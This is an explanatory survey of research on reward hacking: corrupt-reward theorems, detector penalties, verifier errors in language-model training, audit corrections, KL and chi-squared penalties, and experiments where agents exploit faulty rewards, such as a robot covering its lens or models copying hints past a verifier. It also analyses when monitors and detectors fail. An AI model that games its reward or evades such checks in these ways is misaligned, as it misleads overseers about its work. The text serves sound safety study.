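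Everitt and colleagues find this unsurprising, since unlimited corruption removes any link between what the agent observes and what the designer wants. Their next theorem is more worrying because it allows much less corruption. It assumes that only a few risky states can be corrupt (the proof needs just two), that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that high rewards are common. They also consider an agent that knows rewards may be corrupt and uses them only as evidence about the true reward. They construct environments with n risky states where even this agent's average regret approaches 1 − 1/n per step, or 0.99 for 100 states. The agent settles in the state that looks best and cannot tell from its observations that this state is corrupt.

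In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns about a state's reward only while it is in that state, so it gets no evidence against a falsely high reward. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can learn the true reward if it can also observe states from elsewhere. If at most m states are corrupt, the agent needs either one observation point known to be safe or more than 2m observation points for each state. With one corrupt state, three observation points are enough, because at least two of them must show the true reward.

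The robot could, for example, ask someone in the kitchen whether standing in the shower deserves any reward. Careful human evaluations in a laboratory can also meet the condition. Watching a person act may not meet it, because the agent learns mainly about states close to its own. The theorem covers errors that depend on where the agent is when it observes the reward. If a supervisor misjudges a behaviour the same way everywhere, a majority vote would also be wrong.

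When richer data are unavailable, Everitt and colleagues suggest quantilisation. The agent lists the states whose observed reward exceeds a threshold and picks one at random, instead of choosing the state with the highest observed reward. If at most 0.1% of states are corrupt and the other assumptions hold, the average regret is at most about 0.06 per step. The method does not identify the corrupt states, and it relies on true high rewards being far more common than false ones. This may not hold where an agent can carry out one exploit in many ways.

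### How large the robot's penalty must be

The robot with the covered lens makes it possible to calculate what a detector has to achieve. A valid reading still takes two steps and a covered one takes one. Suppose the detector flags covered readings at rate d and valid readings at rate f, and each flag costs p points. The expected rewards per step are:

- valid work: (1 − pf)/2
- covered readings: 1 − pd
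- idleness: 0

Valid work beats covered readings when (1 − pf)/2 > 1 − pd, which rearranges to p(2d − f) > 1. It beats idleness when pf < 1. The penalty must therefore satisfy

1/(2d − f) < p < 1/f

Such a p exists only if f < 2d − f, which means d must exceed f. If the detector never flags valid work, the upper limit disappears and any d above 0 is enough.

For a detector with d = 0.9 and f = 0.1, any penalty p between about 0.59 and 10 works. With d = 0.3 and f = 0.4, p would have to be above 5 and below 2.5, so no value works.

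| Detector | Penalty p | Valid work, per step | Covered readings, per step | Best policy for the penalised reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d = 0.9, f = 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.475 | 0.55 | Cover the lens |
| d = 0.9, f = 0.1 | 5 | 0.25 | −3.5 | Work |
| d = 0.9, f = 0.1 | 12 | −0.1 | −9.8 | Do nothing |
| d = 0.3, f = 0.4 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | Cover the lens |
| d = 0.3, f = 0.4 | 6 | −0.7 | −0.8 | Do nothing |

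The requirement that d exceed f does not depend on how much reward the cheating earns. If covered readings were k times as fast as valid ones, the first condition would become p(kd − f) > k − 1, and a workable p would still exist exactly when d > f. With k = 10, the good detector needs a penalty of just over 1 instead of 0.59.

The two definitions of hackability also give different results in the middle row for the good detector. With p = 5, working is the best policy, so the penalised reward passes the test in *Correlated Proxies* for any base policy. It fails Skalse and colleagues' test because it ranks an idle robot above one that delivers some valid readings. A robot that divides its steps equally between valid and covered readings earns −1.625 per step and delivers a quarter of a valid reading, while an idle robot earns 0 and delivers nothing.

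A new exploit can invalidate the calculation. Suppose the robot finds a way to log one worthless reading per step that the detector never flags. The exploit earns 1 point per step at any p, while valid work earns at most 0.5. Raising the penalty widens the gap, because false alarms then deduct more from valid work and the exploit still loses nothing.

An exploit can get more reward than valid work even if it only partly evades the detector. At p = 5 and f = 0.1, this happens when an equally fast exploit is flagged less than 15% of the time. Raising p to 9 lowers that threshold to about 10.6%, but also cuts the reward for valid work to 0.05 per step. The threshold never falls below f while this reward is positive, so no penalty that keeps it positive can deter an exploit that triggers the detector no more often than valid work does.

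A designer who measures d before training may be misled, because d is an average over the exploits the agent uses at that time. Suppose 95% of covered readings come from a hand over the lens, which the detector always catches, and 5% come from a trick it always misses. Then d is 0.95, but training will shift the robot towards the trick, and d will fall towards 0 even though the detector hasn't changed. The designer also needs a sample of readings that someone has already sorted into valid and invalid to estimate the two rates.

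### What a verifier's record cannot reveal

In language-model training, the designer often has only a verifier. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards), Moya, Thornley and Lin ask how far the verifier's decisions alone can guide a correction. Their verifier gives a reward of 1 to each response it accepts and 0 to the rest. It accepts every correct response but also some wrong ones, which they call hacks. If a is the probability that the verifier accepts a response and h is the share of accepted responses that are hacks, then the probability that a response is correct is a(1 − h). Training raises a but doesn't directly push h down, because hacks and correct responses earn the same reward.

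Correctness falls when the loss from a rising h outweighs the gain from a rising a. To find out when h rises, Moya and colleagues treat training as a smooth movement of the model's parameters in the direction that increases reward fastest. Let s_G, s_H and s_N be the directions that most quickly raise the log-probability of correct, hacked and rejected responses. The log odds of a hack among accepted responses, ln[h/(1 − h)], then grow at the rate

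a(1 − a) × [(s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) + h‖s_H − s_G‖²]

They call the last term hack bias, and it is never negative. Hacks contribute to each update in proportion to their share of accepted responses, so training reinforces them more strongly as they become more common. The other term, correctness-to-hack leakage, is positive when the changes that favour correct responses over rejected ones also favour hacks over correct responses. It can also be negative, and h falls if it is negative enough.

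Small simulations with exact calculations support this. When *a* started at two thirds, correctness rose steadily if *h* began at 0.1, rose and then fell if it began at 0.3, and fell throughout if it began at 0.5. Moya and colleagues then fixed *h* at 0.3, which gave an initial hack bias of 1.2, and changed only the features of the rejected responses. Correctness soon fell with leakage of +1, fell later with −1, and kept rising with −3. The verifier made the same mistakes in all three cases, so its error rate alone would not have predicted these differences.

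Moya and colleagues next ask what a designer could learn from the complete training record, including every prompt, response and verifier decision, along with the model's parameters and updates. They consider every way of labelling the responses as correct or wrong that fits the verifier's decisions. Since the verifier never rejects a correct response, rejected responses are wrong in every such labelling, but accepted responses may be correct or wrong in any combination.

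Three results follow:

- **Detection.** The record is the same whether all accepted responses are correct or some are hacks, since the labels never enter training. Any monitor that relies on the record raises the alarm as often when there are no hacks as when there are.
- **Identification.** Take a labelling with both correct responses and hacks, and swap the two groups. The record stays the same, so a monitor gives the same verdict on each response, and that verdict is wrong under one of the labellings. Its chance of error is at least one half under one or the other.
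- **Control.** Suppose a designer wants a correction that makes hacks less likely without making correct responses less likely. Under the swapped labelling, the same correction makes correct responses less likely. No method that uses only the record can guarantee success under both.

The last result covers many penalties. Moya and colleagues apply it to penalties on distance from a reference policy, on the size of the reward gradient, and on changes in the relative probability of two responses. Each penalty depends on the policy, the verifier or a fixed reference, none of which changes when the labels are swapped. In a simulation of the gradient penalty, changing its weight changed which of two labellings benefited, but the two never benefited at the same recorded time.

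The robot's penalty condition leads to the same conclusion. If a detector uses only the training record, swapping which outputs count as valid and which as invalid also swaps d and f. A detector with d above f under one labelling therefore has d below f under the other, where no penalty works, whatever its size.

These results depend on requiring a guarantee under every compatible labelling, and many such labellings are absurd. In the digit-conversion experiment, the prompt contains the rule table, so anyone who applies it can see that an answer with a wrong beginning is wrong. The swapped labelling, which counts that answer as correct, fits the verifier's decisions but contradicts the task. Moya and colleagues state that knowledge of the task can exclude such labellings and that their proofs then no longer apply. Excluding them removes this obstacle but doesn't guarantee that a correction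 will work.

The theorems therefore leave open the possibility that a person or a language model reading the responses will spot hacks, because such a reader has knowledge of what a correct answer looks like that doesn't come from the verifier's decisions. The results give reason to doubt the narrower claim that more logging or a better-tuned penalty could make up for a verifier that cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. Like the no-free-lunch theorem, they depend on allowing almost any hidden truth, and they are useful for showing where extra information has to be added.

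The other assumptions matter less to this conclusion. Real verifiers sometimes reject correct responses, but allowing for that only enlarges the set of possible labellings, which still includes the ones used in the proof. The control result requires improvement at every instant, which is stricter than a designer needs. But the method would still fail if judged only at the end of the run, because a final fall in hacks under one labelling is a final fall in correct responses under the other. The proofs do not cover a verifier that changes during training, for instance because engineers add tests, since new tests can carry new information about correctness.

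### Correcting training with audits

Moya and colleagues propose obtaining some of the missing information through audits, each of which reveals whether a particular accepted response is correct. The training program uses the audited hacks to estimate which change to the model would make hacks more likely, then subtracts that change from the update.

On its own, this raw correction can also suppress correct responses, because they depend on the same parameters as hacks. Moya and colleagues therefore remove the part of the correction that would slow the growth of acceptance, and call the result projected audit correction. Accepted responses are either correct or hacks, so if acceptance grows as before, the correction must raise correct responses by as much as it reduces hacks.

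They prove that it lowers hacks and raises correctness when audits cover all the hacks the model produces and the correction is strong enough to overcome the pressure from the verifier. Over a training run of length t, the share of hacks obeys the bound

h(t) ≤ e^(−λκt) h(0) + (D/4λκ)(1 − e^(−λκt))

Here λ is the weight of the correction, κ is a lower bound on how effectively it acts, and D is an upper bound on the pressure towards hacks. The initial share of hacks fades, but steady pressure can keep some hacks in place. The proof requires the correction to stay effective throughout the run, which a designer cannot assume as the model changes.

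Moya and colleagues tested the method under ordinary training with Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model, on the digit-conversion task. Each prompt contained a hint with a wrong beginning and a correct last pair, so the verifier accepted answers that copied the hint. The model first learned from a mixture of correct, copied and rejected answers, then went through 20 rounds of reinforcement learning, with 320 responses in all and no distance penalty. The averages over five runs on test prompts were as follows.

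| Training | Accepted responses audited | Accepted by the verifier | Correct | Hacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | 69.5% | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| Verifier reward only | None | 99.4% | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| Raw audit correction | All | 99.7% | 98.4% | 1.2% |
| Projected audit correction | All | 98.9% | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| Raw audit correction | A quarter | 99.5% | 96.1% | 3.4% |
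| Projected audit correction | A quarter | 99.5% | 95.2% | 4.4% |

Acceptance ended near 99% in every trained model, so a designer watching the reward could not have distinguished 2% correctness from 98%. When a quarter of accepted responses were audited, the projected method averaged 72 audits per run, compared with about 293 under full auditing, and lost only 2 percentage points of correctness.

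The projection mattered less than the audits. On a separate set of prompts, the projected method had reached 85.0% correctness after five rounds and the raw method 65.6%, but the raw method then caught up and finished slightly ahead. The raw method's acceptance rate dipped early in four of the five runs, so it did well without following the smooth path that the theory prescribes.

This was an easy test for auditing because a short program could check every answer perfectly, and hacks were so common from the start that even a few audits found many of them. Audits would probably miss an exploit that appeared in one response in a thousand, because checking one in four of 320 responses would catch 0.08 cases on average. The comparison also had no run that used the audited labels as the reward. With full auditing, the designers already knew which accepted responses were correct and could have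 rewarded only those.

Random audits satisfy the robot's penalty condition unusually well. An auditor who checks a quarter of the readings and makes no mistakes has d = 0.25 and f = 0, so any penalty above 2 points makes valid work the best policy. For exploits that nobody has foreseen, d is still 0.25 if the auditor can recognise the result as worthless, but it is 0 for any exploit that deceives the auditor.

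## Proofs about penalties for straying from a reference policy

Audits give a designer new information about individual outputs, whereas a distance penalty relies on a trusted reference policy. Mathematicians can derive exactly which policy such a penalty favours and when that policy beats the reference.

### Why designers penalise distance

Most of this theory concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a way of training language models. People compare pairs of answers, designers fit a reward model to predict which one people prefer, and the language model trains on the reward model's scores. Those scores are more reliable for text similar to the reward model's training data. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes this as the main reason for the KL penalty, which keeps the trained model's output close to such text.

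The penalty also preserves variety. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that a model trained on reward alone earns the most reward by always giving the highest-scoring answer, even if the reward is perfect. The penalty can therefore improve a language model's output without correcting any error in its reward.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

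Written out in full, with r(y) as the proxy reward for an output y, the penalised objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln[π(y)/π_ref(y)]

Now define a policy that reweights the reference policy by the exponential of the reward:

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here Z is the reference policy's average of exp(r(y)/β), which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β ln[π\*(y)/π_ref(y)] + β ln Z. Substituting this into the objective leaves

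J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π\*)

The first term is the same for every policy. KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies match, so π\* is the unique best policy. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, gives a similar derivation and notes that Z must be finite, which is true whenever the reward has an upper limit. He traces the formula to control theory in the 2000s and says that language model researchers largely rediscovered it.

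He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, use the formula to compare two outputs:

π\*(y₁)/π\*(y₂) = [π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] × exp([r(y₁) − r(y₂)]/β)

Suppose two answers are equally likely under the reference policy, but the proxy reward scores the worse one 2 points higher. At β = 1 the best policy gives the worse answer about 7.4 times as often as the better one, and at β = 0.5 about 55 times as often. Even at β = 10 it gives the worse answer 1.2 times as often, and no larger β would make the better answer more likely than the worse one.

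The penalty helps more if the reference policy already avoids the worse answer. If that answer starts out 100 times less likely than the better one, it stays less likely as long as β is above about 0.43. An answer that the reference policy never gives keeps a probability of zero, whatever its reward.

The robot with the covered lens can show the effect on the true objective. Suppose the reference robot idles for 50% of its steps, works properly for 45% and covers its lens for 5%. These earn 0, 0.5 and 1 point per step, as before. Treating each step as a separate choice, the formula gives these policies:

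| Weight of the penalty | Idle | Valid work | Lens covered | Valid readings per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 50% | 45% | 5% | 0.225 |
| β = 1 | 36% | 54% | 10% | 0.27 |
| β = 0.4 | 19% | 59% | 23% | 0.29 |
| β = 0.2 | 4% | 41% | 55% | 0.20 |
| β = 0.1 | 0% | 6% | 94% | 0.03 |

As β falls, the robot first delivers more valid readings because it idles less, then fewer because it covers its lens more. Experiments on learned rewards have measured the same rise and fall. The proxy reward rises with each row, so a designer who watches only the proxy reward cannot tell that β = 0.4 is better than β = 0.2.

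The penalty also suppresses good outputs. He et al., who train image generators, observe that if two images earn the same reward but the reference policy rarely produces one of them, the best policy under the penalty will rarely produce it either. They therefore penalise only the roughly 10% of images that the training reward ranks much higher than two other reward models do. Comparing the rankings adds information that the reference policy lacks, but it will miss any error that all three reward models share.

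### Errors with heavy tails

Kwa and colleagues study rewards for which Z is infinite, so that the formula gives no best policy. They write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true utility and X is the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of a value above x, written F̄(x), falls more slowly than any exponential:

e^(tx) F̄(x) → ∞ as x → ∞, for every t > 0

Otherwise it is light-tailed. For example, the chance of a value above 100 is 1 in 10,000 for a heavy tail that falls as 1/x², but about 4 in 10⁴⁴ for a light tail that falls as e^(−x).

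The first theorem shows that for any heavy-tailed distribution of rewards, any target average reward, and any positive limit on KL divergence, there is another distribution that exceeds the target and stays within the limit. Theorem 3 extends this result to policies in settings like text generation, where each action adds a token and the reward depends only on the finished text.

Suppose the reference policy takes some action with probability 0.000001, and the proxy reward wrongly scores that action at a million points. Raising the probability to 0.001 costs

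0.001 ln(0.001/0.000001) + 0.999 ln(0.999/0.999999) ≈ 0.006 nats

and gains about 1,000 points on average. The penalty would outweigh that gain only if β were about 170,000, and at that weight the policy could hardly learn anything from ordinary differences in reward.

Exploiting a rarer and larger error would take even less KL divergence from the reference policy. If a one-in-a-billion action has a proxy reward of a billion points, raising its probability to one in a million gains the same 1,000 points for about 0.000006 nats. In general, raising the probability of rewards above t to c/t adds at least about c to the average and takes about (c/t) ln[1/F̄(t)] nats, where F̄(t) is the probability of a reward above t under the reference policy. With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks towards zero as t rises. With a tail of e^(−t), the logarithm equals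 t, and the divergence stays near c.

No value of β closes this loophole, because the reward can grow without limit while the KL divergence stays tiny. The resulting policy behaves almost exactly like the reference policy and is about as useful. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They prove that such policies exist but not that training finds them. They think reward and KL divergence would more likely both grow during training.

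Theorem 4 shows that if V and X are light-tailed and independent, and V has no upper limit, then the true utility of the best policy grows without limit as β approaches zero. This is the favourable case. The reweighting factor exp(U/β) is the product of exp(V/β) and exp(X/β). Because V and X are independent, the second factor does not affect the distribution of V, which is the same as if the designer had rewarded V alone.

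To see which case is more realistic, Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other called Starling 7B-alpha. They used both to score 30,000 strings of random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by the language model Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia model's scores on random strings and Starling's scores on Llama's texts both looked close to a normal distribution, which is light-tailed. Starling's scores on random strings were ambiguous.

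Sampling rarely produces strings with extreme scores, so they also searched directly for strings that Starling would score highly. The best string scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for Llama's own texts. A policy that produced this string 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 points and would diverge from Llama by 13.35 nats. This is far less reward for the divergence than the million-point action gives, although the search covered only a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings.

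These tests measured the tail of the reward, and a light-tailed reward suggests but does not prove that the error is light-tailed too. Kwa and colleagues also doubt that errors are independent of true utility. They give an example in which true utility follows a normal distribution and the reward is exact for very good and very bad answers but noisy for middling ones. Selecting for ever higher scores then picks middling answers with large errors, and average utility falls back to its starting level. The errors in this example are light-tailed and average zero at every level of utility. Kwa and colleagues think this kind of dependence may explain why experimenters have seen over-optimisation even though the reward models they tested look light-tailed.

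Other proofs also point to the importance of dependence between the true value and the error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, showed that the tail of the error determines whether optimising a measure too far is useless or harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the assumption of independence. If the true value and the error are jointly normal and the true value varies more than the error, selecting higher scores still raises the true value. In another of their examples, large errors tend to accompany low true values, and selection drives the true value towards its minimum. The decline is faster when the error has a lighter tail, so a light tail alone does not guarantee safety.

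A reward with an upper limit rules out catastrophic Goodhart. But Kwa and colleagues warn that a limit can create a new error. For example, the reward of an agent trading shares would no longer reflect gains and losses beyond the limit. A limit also does little about moderate errors that are easy to reach. The robot, for example, never earns more than 1 point per step, yet at β = 0.1 it covers its lens 94% of the time.

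### Penalising a change in the states visited

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan's *Correlated Proxies* proposes a different penalty to prevent reward hacking, which it defines as earning less true reward than the reference policy. It requires the proxy and true rewards to have a positive correlation, here called ρ, on the reference policy's behaviour. The two rewards can differ by any amount elsewhere.

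The usual KL penalty compares the probabilities of actions in each state. Over many steps, a small change in actions can lead to very different states. Suppose a robot chooses between two rooms at the start of a 1,000-step run and then stays there, and every reading in the second room is invalid. The reference robot chooses the second room 1% of the time. Raising this to 99% adds about 4.5 nats to the penalty once, but the robot can collect extra proxy reward at every remaining step.

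In a simulation of diabetes treatment, Laidlaw and colleagues found that a policy could stay close to the reference in its insulin doses and still push glucose far outside the healthy range. The policy gave slightly less insulin each time because the proxy reward counted the cost of insulin. They also proved that for a very broad class of penalties on action probabilities, including KL, the penalised objective favours a policy worse than the reference in some environments.

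They therefore compare occupancy measures. An occupancy measure μ(s, a) is the share of time a policy spends in state s taking action a, with later steps counting for less. They also replace KL with the chi-squared divergence:

χ² = Σ [μ(s, a) − μ_ref(s, a)]² / μ_ref(s, a)

Dividing by μ_ref heavily penalizes visits to states that the reference policy rarely visits. Kwa and colleagues point out that KL divergence has the same weakness with heavy tails when it compares states, so changing what the penalty compares would not be enough on its own.

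Let ΔT and ΔP be the gains in true and proxy reward over the reference policy, each divided by that reward's standard deviation under the reference policy. The main theorem in *Correlated Proxies* is

ΔT ≥ (1/ρ) [ΔP − √((1 − ρ²)χ²)]

The proof first scales the proxy and true rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy, then subtracts ρ times the true reward from the proxy reward. The remainder has variance 1 − ρ². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a change of policy can raise the remainder's average by at most √((1 − ρ²)χ²). Any further gain in proxy reward must come from an increase in the true reward.

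The same inequality caps the proxy gain ΔP at √χ². With a correlation of 0.8, a policy is certain to beat the reference if its proxy gain exceeds 60% of that cap, but with a correlation of 0.2, the gain must exceed 98% for the same guarantee.

For the robot that idles half the time, the correlation is about 0.69, mainly because both rewards give nothing for idling. Using the weight that the theorem recommends, the penalty gives these results:

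| Policy | Idle | Valid work | Lens covered | Proxy reward per step | Penalty per step | Valid readings per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 50% | 45% | 5% | 0.275 | 0 | 0.225 |
| Best for the proxy reward alone | 0% | 0% | 100% | 1 | 0.93 | 0 |
| Best after the penalty | 0% | 78% | 22% | 0.61 | 0.24 | 0.39 |

The penalised robot delivers 0.39 valid readings per step, compared with at most 0.29 under the KL penalty at any β. It also covers its lens more than four times as often as the reference robot. The theorem guarantees more true reward in total, but a policy can earn that reward while producing more invalid records.

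In principle, the new penalty also handles the action that the proxy reward scores at a million. That action alone gives the proxy reward a standard deviation of about 1,000 under the reference policy. If the proxy reward's correlation with the true reward is close to zero, raising the action's probability to 0.001 carries a penalty of about 1,000 points, which cancels the gain. But a designer who estimated the standard deviation from 10,000 reference actions would have a 99% chance of never seeing this one and therefore setting the penalty far too low.

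### What the guarantee needs from the reference policy

The theorem applies only to policies that keep to states and actions that sometimes occur under the reference policy. If the reference policy never covers the robot's lens, a policy that does so has infinite chi-squared divergence from it, and the theorem does not apply. The penalty then rules out covering the lens, which is useful, but it also rules out any good method that the reference policy never tries.

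The proxy and true rewards must also be positively correlated over the reference policy's behaviour. Suppose the reference robot never idles and divides its time between valid work and covered readings. The proxy reward is then higher whenever the true reward is lower, so the correlation is −1 and the theorem gives no guarantee. To check the correlation, the designer needs true scores for at least a sample of the reference policy's behaviour.

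*Correlated Proxies* also includes a corollary that if the reference policy is near-optimal and the penalised objective does not fall, the trained policy is near-optimal too. However, at any correlation between 0 and 1, there are environments where some policy beats the reference on both rewards but the bound never rises above zero. In these environments, the penalty would prevent hacking without allowing any provable improvement.

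Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalty in five environments. In the diabetes simulation, the reference policy scored −72.6 on the true reward (in thousands), and training on the proxy reward alone lowered this to −599.0. The usual KL penalty on actions brought the score back to −73.4, and the chi-squared penalty on states and actions raised it to −47.6. Training directly on the true reward gave −43.4. For a chatbot giving a single response, penalizing actions alone is equivalent to penalizing states and actions together. The chatbot scored 16.94 when trained with a chi-squared penalty and 16.81 with a KL penalty, compared with 16.37 for the reference policy.

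These scores use the best weight found for each penalty. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, object that the original method picks its weight by checking the true reward, which a designer normally cannot do. Their own method trains against the worst true reward that fits an assumed correlation. This gives the bound

ΔT ≥ ρΔP − √(1 − ρ²) √(χ² − ΔP²)

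This bound turns positive at the same point as the earlier one, so it certifies the same policies as improvements, but it can guarantee a larger gain. With a correlation of 0.8, a χ² of 1 and a proxy gain of 0.8, the guaranteed gain rises from 0.25 to 0.28. The designer still has to assume a correlation, and Liu and colleagues say that no principled method exists for choosing the best value.

Liu and colleagues also found that policies trained with the original penalty still visited states that the reference policy never reached. Large environments have too many states to count, so the program estimates occupancy with a second neural network trained to distinguish the two policies' behaviour. This network had not been trained enough to recognise the unfamiliar states, and training it for longer greatly reduced the visits. In the diabetes and pandemic simulations, it flagged no unfamiliar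 states, but the researchers could not rule out that it was missing rare ones.

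## Experiments with hand-written rewards

In a simple simulator, a program can recognise invalid actions without error, so researchers can test a penalty without also testing a detector. Small experiments of this kind show that a penalty can spoil an agent's training even when it applies only to invalid actions.

### Three ways to score an invalid action

In *A Multiagent CyberBattleSim for RL Cyber Operation Agents*, Kunz, Fisher and colleagues (2023) trained an agent to attack a simulated computer network of ten nodes. The agent could exploit a weakness on a node it held, exploit one on another node, or use stolen credentials to connect to a node and take it over. The simulator rewarded each action according to its type, its result and the value of the node.

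Many of the agent's possible actions were invalid at any given moment. To connect, for instance, it had to specify a node, a port and a set of credentials, and many combinations did not work. The original simulator crashed on invalid actions, so Kunz and colleagues wrote a program that silently replaced each one with a random valid action. They then compared three rules for rewarding the agent.

| Reward after an invalid action | Score |
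|---|---|
| −1 | 0 |
| Whatever the replacement action earned | 283 |
| 0 | 359 |

The score is the average total reward in test runs of up to 2,000 steps, with no further training and nobody defending the network, so it measures how far the attacker got.

Under the penalty, the agent kept to actions that were always valid, even if they earned nothing, and never used the connect action. It did worse than an untrained agent. In another test, with a defender present, an agent that picked valid actions at random collected about 61 points in 140 steps.

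Removing the penalty let the agent spread through the network but also credited invalid choices with rewards that other actions had earned, so the agent had trouble telling which of its choices worked. With a reward of 0, an invalid choice was neither rewarded nor penalized, and the agent could keep trying connections until it found a valid one.

The penalty for each failed connection discouraged the agent from trying the action it needed most, although it did not make inaction the best policy. A sequence of valid attacks earns the same reward under all three rules, and the penalty never fell on a valid action. In the earlier example of the robot with the covered lens, any sufficiently large penalty would work with a detector this accurate. But that calculation concerns the best policy, and this agent had to find a good policy by trial and error in 300,000 training steps.

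This is one small test, and Kunz and colleagues report neither a margin of error for it nor the number of training runs. When they later tested an attacker trained under the zero-reward rule, it scored 320.6 ± 34.1, about halfway between 283 and 359. The advantage of zero reward over simply removing the penalty may therefore be smaller than it appears in the table. Variation between runs could not explain the failure under the penalty, which is much too large.

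### Blocking invalid actions

Huang and Ontañón compared penalties with masking, which sets the probability of an invalid action to practically zero. Their agent played a strategy game in which a worker earned 1 point for gathering a resource and 1 more for delivering it to base. For each action, the agent had to choose the square of the unit that would carry it out. A random choice of square was valid 12.5% of the time on the smallest map, but only about 0.3% of the time on the largest, where usually only 2 of the 576 squares held a unit the agent could use.

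The table gives the average reward per game at the end of training, over four training runs.

| Map | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 0.01 | No penalty | Mask | Mask removed after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 0 | 40 | 30.3 | 40 | 33.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 40 | 25.9 |
| 16 × 16 | 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 40 | 17.3 |
| 24 × 24 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 40 | 17.4 |

On the smallest map, the agent learned the task either perfectly or not at all, depending on the size of the penalty. On the larger maps, no penalty led the agents to learn the task, although most stopped the behaviour they targeted. With a penalty of 0.01, the agents almost never chose an invalid unit by the end of training, but they also gathered almost nothing.

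The "no penalty" column is closest to the zero-reward rule that worked best in the network experiment, because an invalid action earned nothing. Here it failed on every map but the smallest. On the largest map the agent still chose an empty square in about 198 of a game's 200 steps. One probable reason for the difference is that the network program replaced each invalid action with a valid one, so the attacker kept reaching new situations. In the strategy game an invalid action wasted the turn, so the agent rarely earned a reward and had little to learn from, even though the reward was correct.

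Agents trained with masking solved the task on all four maps, even though the mask blocked invalid choices only for the unit and the attack target. But when the mask was removed, an agent trained on the largest map chose an empty square about 150 times per game, because its training had never discouraged this. A designer who trains agents with a mask therefore has to keep using it afterwards or expect worse results.

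### One behaviour with two causes

An agent may do the wrong thing because it learned the best policy for a faulty reward, or because it failed to learn the best policy for a sound one. In *Q-Learning Lab*, Jueng (2026) produced both cases on the same five-by-five grid. The agent starts in one corner and earns 10 points for reaching the opposite corner, eight steps away. It loses 0.1 points for any other step, and the discount factor γ is 0.95. Two pits, each four steps from the start, end the run, and the agent normally loses 10 points for entering one.

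Jueng first changed the reward for falling into a pit to +5 and trained ten agents for 600 runs each. All ten learned to walk into a pit. Yet the best policy for this reward still goes to the far corner. If R is the reward for a pit, the two routes are worth

- far corner: 10γ⁷ − 0.1(1 + γ + … + γ⁶) ≈ 6.38
- pit: Rγ³ − 0.1(1 + γ + γ²) ≈ 0.857R − 0.285

With R = 5, the pit is worth about 4.0. The agents chose it because it was closer and ended the run, so they rarely reached the corner and did not learn its value. Jueng at first mistook this for reward hacking.

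The two routes are worth the same when R is 7.774. When Jueng raised R to 20, a pit was worth 16.86, and all ten agents again learned to walk into one, which this time was the best policy for a misspecified reward.

The two cases need different repairs. When the pit is worth +5, more exploration could lead the agent to the corner. A potential-based term, which guides learning without changing the best policy, might also help. At +20 neither would help, because an agent that learned more thoroughly would only enter the pit more reliably. The designer has to bring the pit's reward below 7.774, for instance with a penalty of 12.5 points. But that would leave the pit worth 7.5 points, and the agents had missed the corner when a pit was worth only 5. With the same training they would probably still end up in the pit, and the designer might wrongly conclude that the penalty was too small.

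Jueng could distinguish the two cases because a computer can work out the exact best policy for a grid of 25 squares. Designers of larger systems usually can't do this.

### How more capable agents responded to faulty rewards

By 2022 researchers had many examples of reward hacking but few systematic experiments on when it occurs. Pan and colleagues studied how reward hacking changed as agents became more capable. They used the Atari game Riverraid and simulations of traffic, a patient with diabetes, and a pandemic, the last based on data from Austin, Texas. For their nine faulty proxy rewards, they trained neural networks whose sizes varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

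With five of the nine proxies, larger networks earned less true reward, and in four of those five the drop was sudden. One of these cases involved self-driving cars joining a highway from a ramp. The proxy rewarded high average speed, while the true objective was a short average commute. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger ones stopped their cars on the ramp so that the far more numerous highway cars never had to slow down. This raised the average speed but left the passengers on the ramp stuck. Pan and colleagues call such a sudden change a phase transition and warn that designers cannot predict it by extrapolating from smaller agents.

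In their small set of proxies, a penalty of the wrong size was also usually less harmful than a missing or mistaken quantity. Four of the proxies included the right considerations but gave one of them too little weight. Only one of these four, which penalised lane changes too lightly, did worse with larger networks. Three of the four proxies that left out a consideration or measured it by something else did worse with larger networks, as did the one that monitored only part of the road.

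Training time and precision of control also affected the true reward, as well as network size. In Riverraid, with a proxy that penalised jerky flying too lightly, larger networks did not lower the true reward, but longer training first raised it and then lowered it. In the traffic simulator, finer control over acceleration lowered the true reward and left the proxy reward about the same.

The number of proxies that count as harmful also depends on what the experimenters chose as the true reward. In the diabetes simulation, Pan and colleagues assumed that patients want cheap treatment, so they made cost the true reward and used a measure of health risk as the proxy. Larger networks lowered the risk but gave more insulin, which counted as a failure. *Correlated Proxies* and later work on the same simulator make health the true reward and cost the proxy.

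Pan and colleagues also tried to detect harmful policies by measuring how far each policy's action probabilities differed from those of a trusted policy, a small network that performed acceptably. By one measure, a harmful policy was further from the trusted policy than an acceptable one was 88.9% of the time on one traffic task. On the pandemic task, the figure was 45.2%, no better than chance. Every measure they tried fell below 60% on at least one of five tasks. A distance penalty relies on a similar comparison and may have the same weakness.

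### Gridworlds with a hidden score

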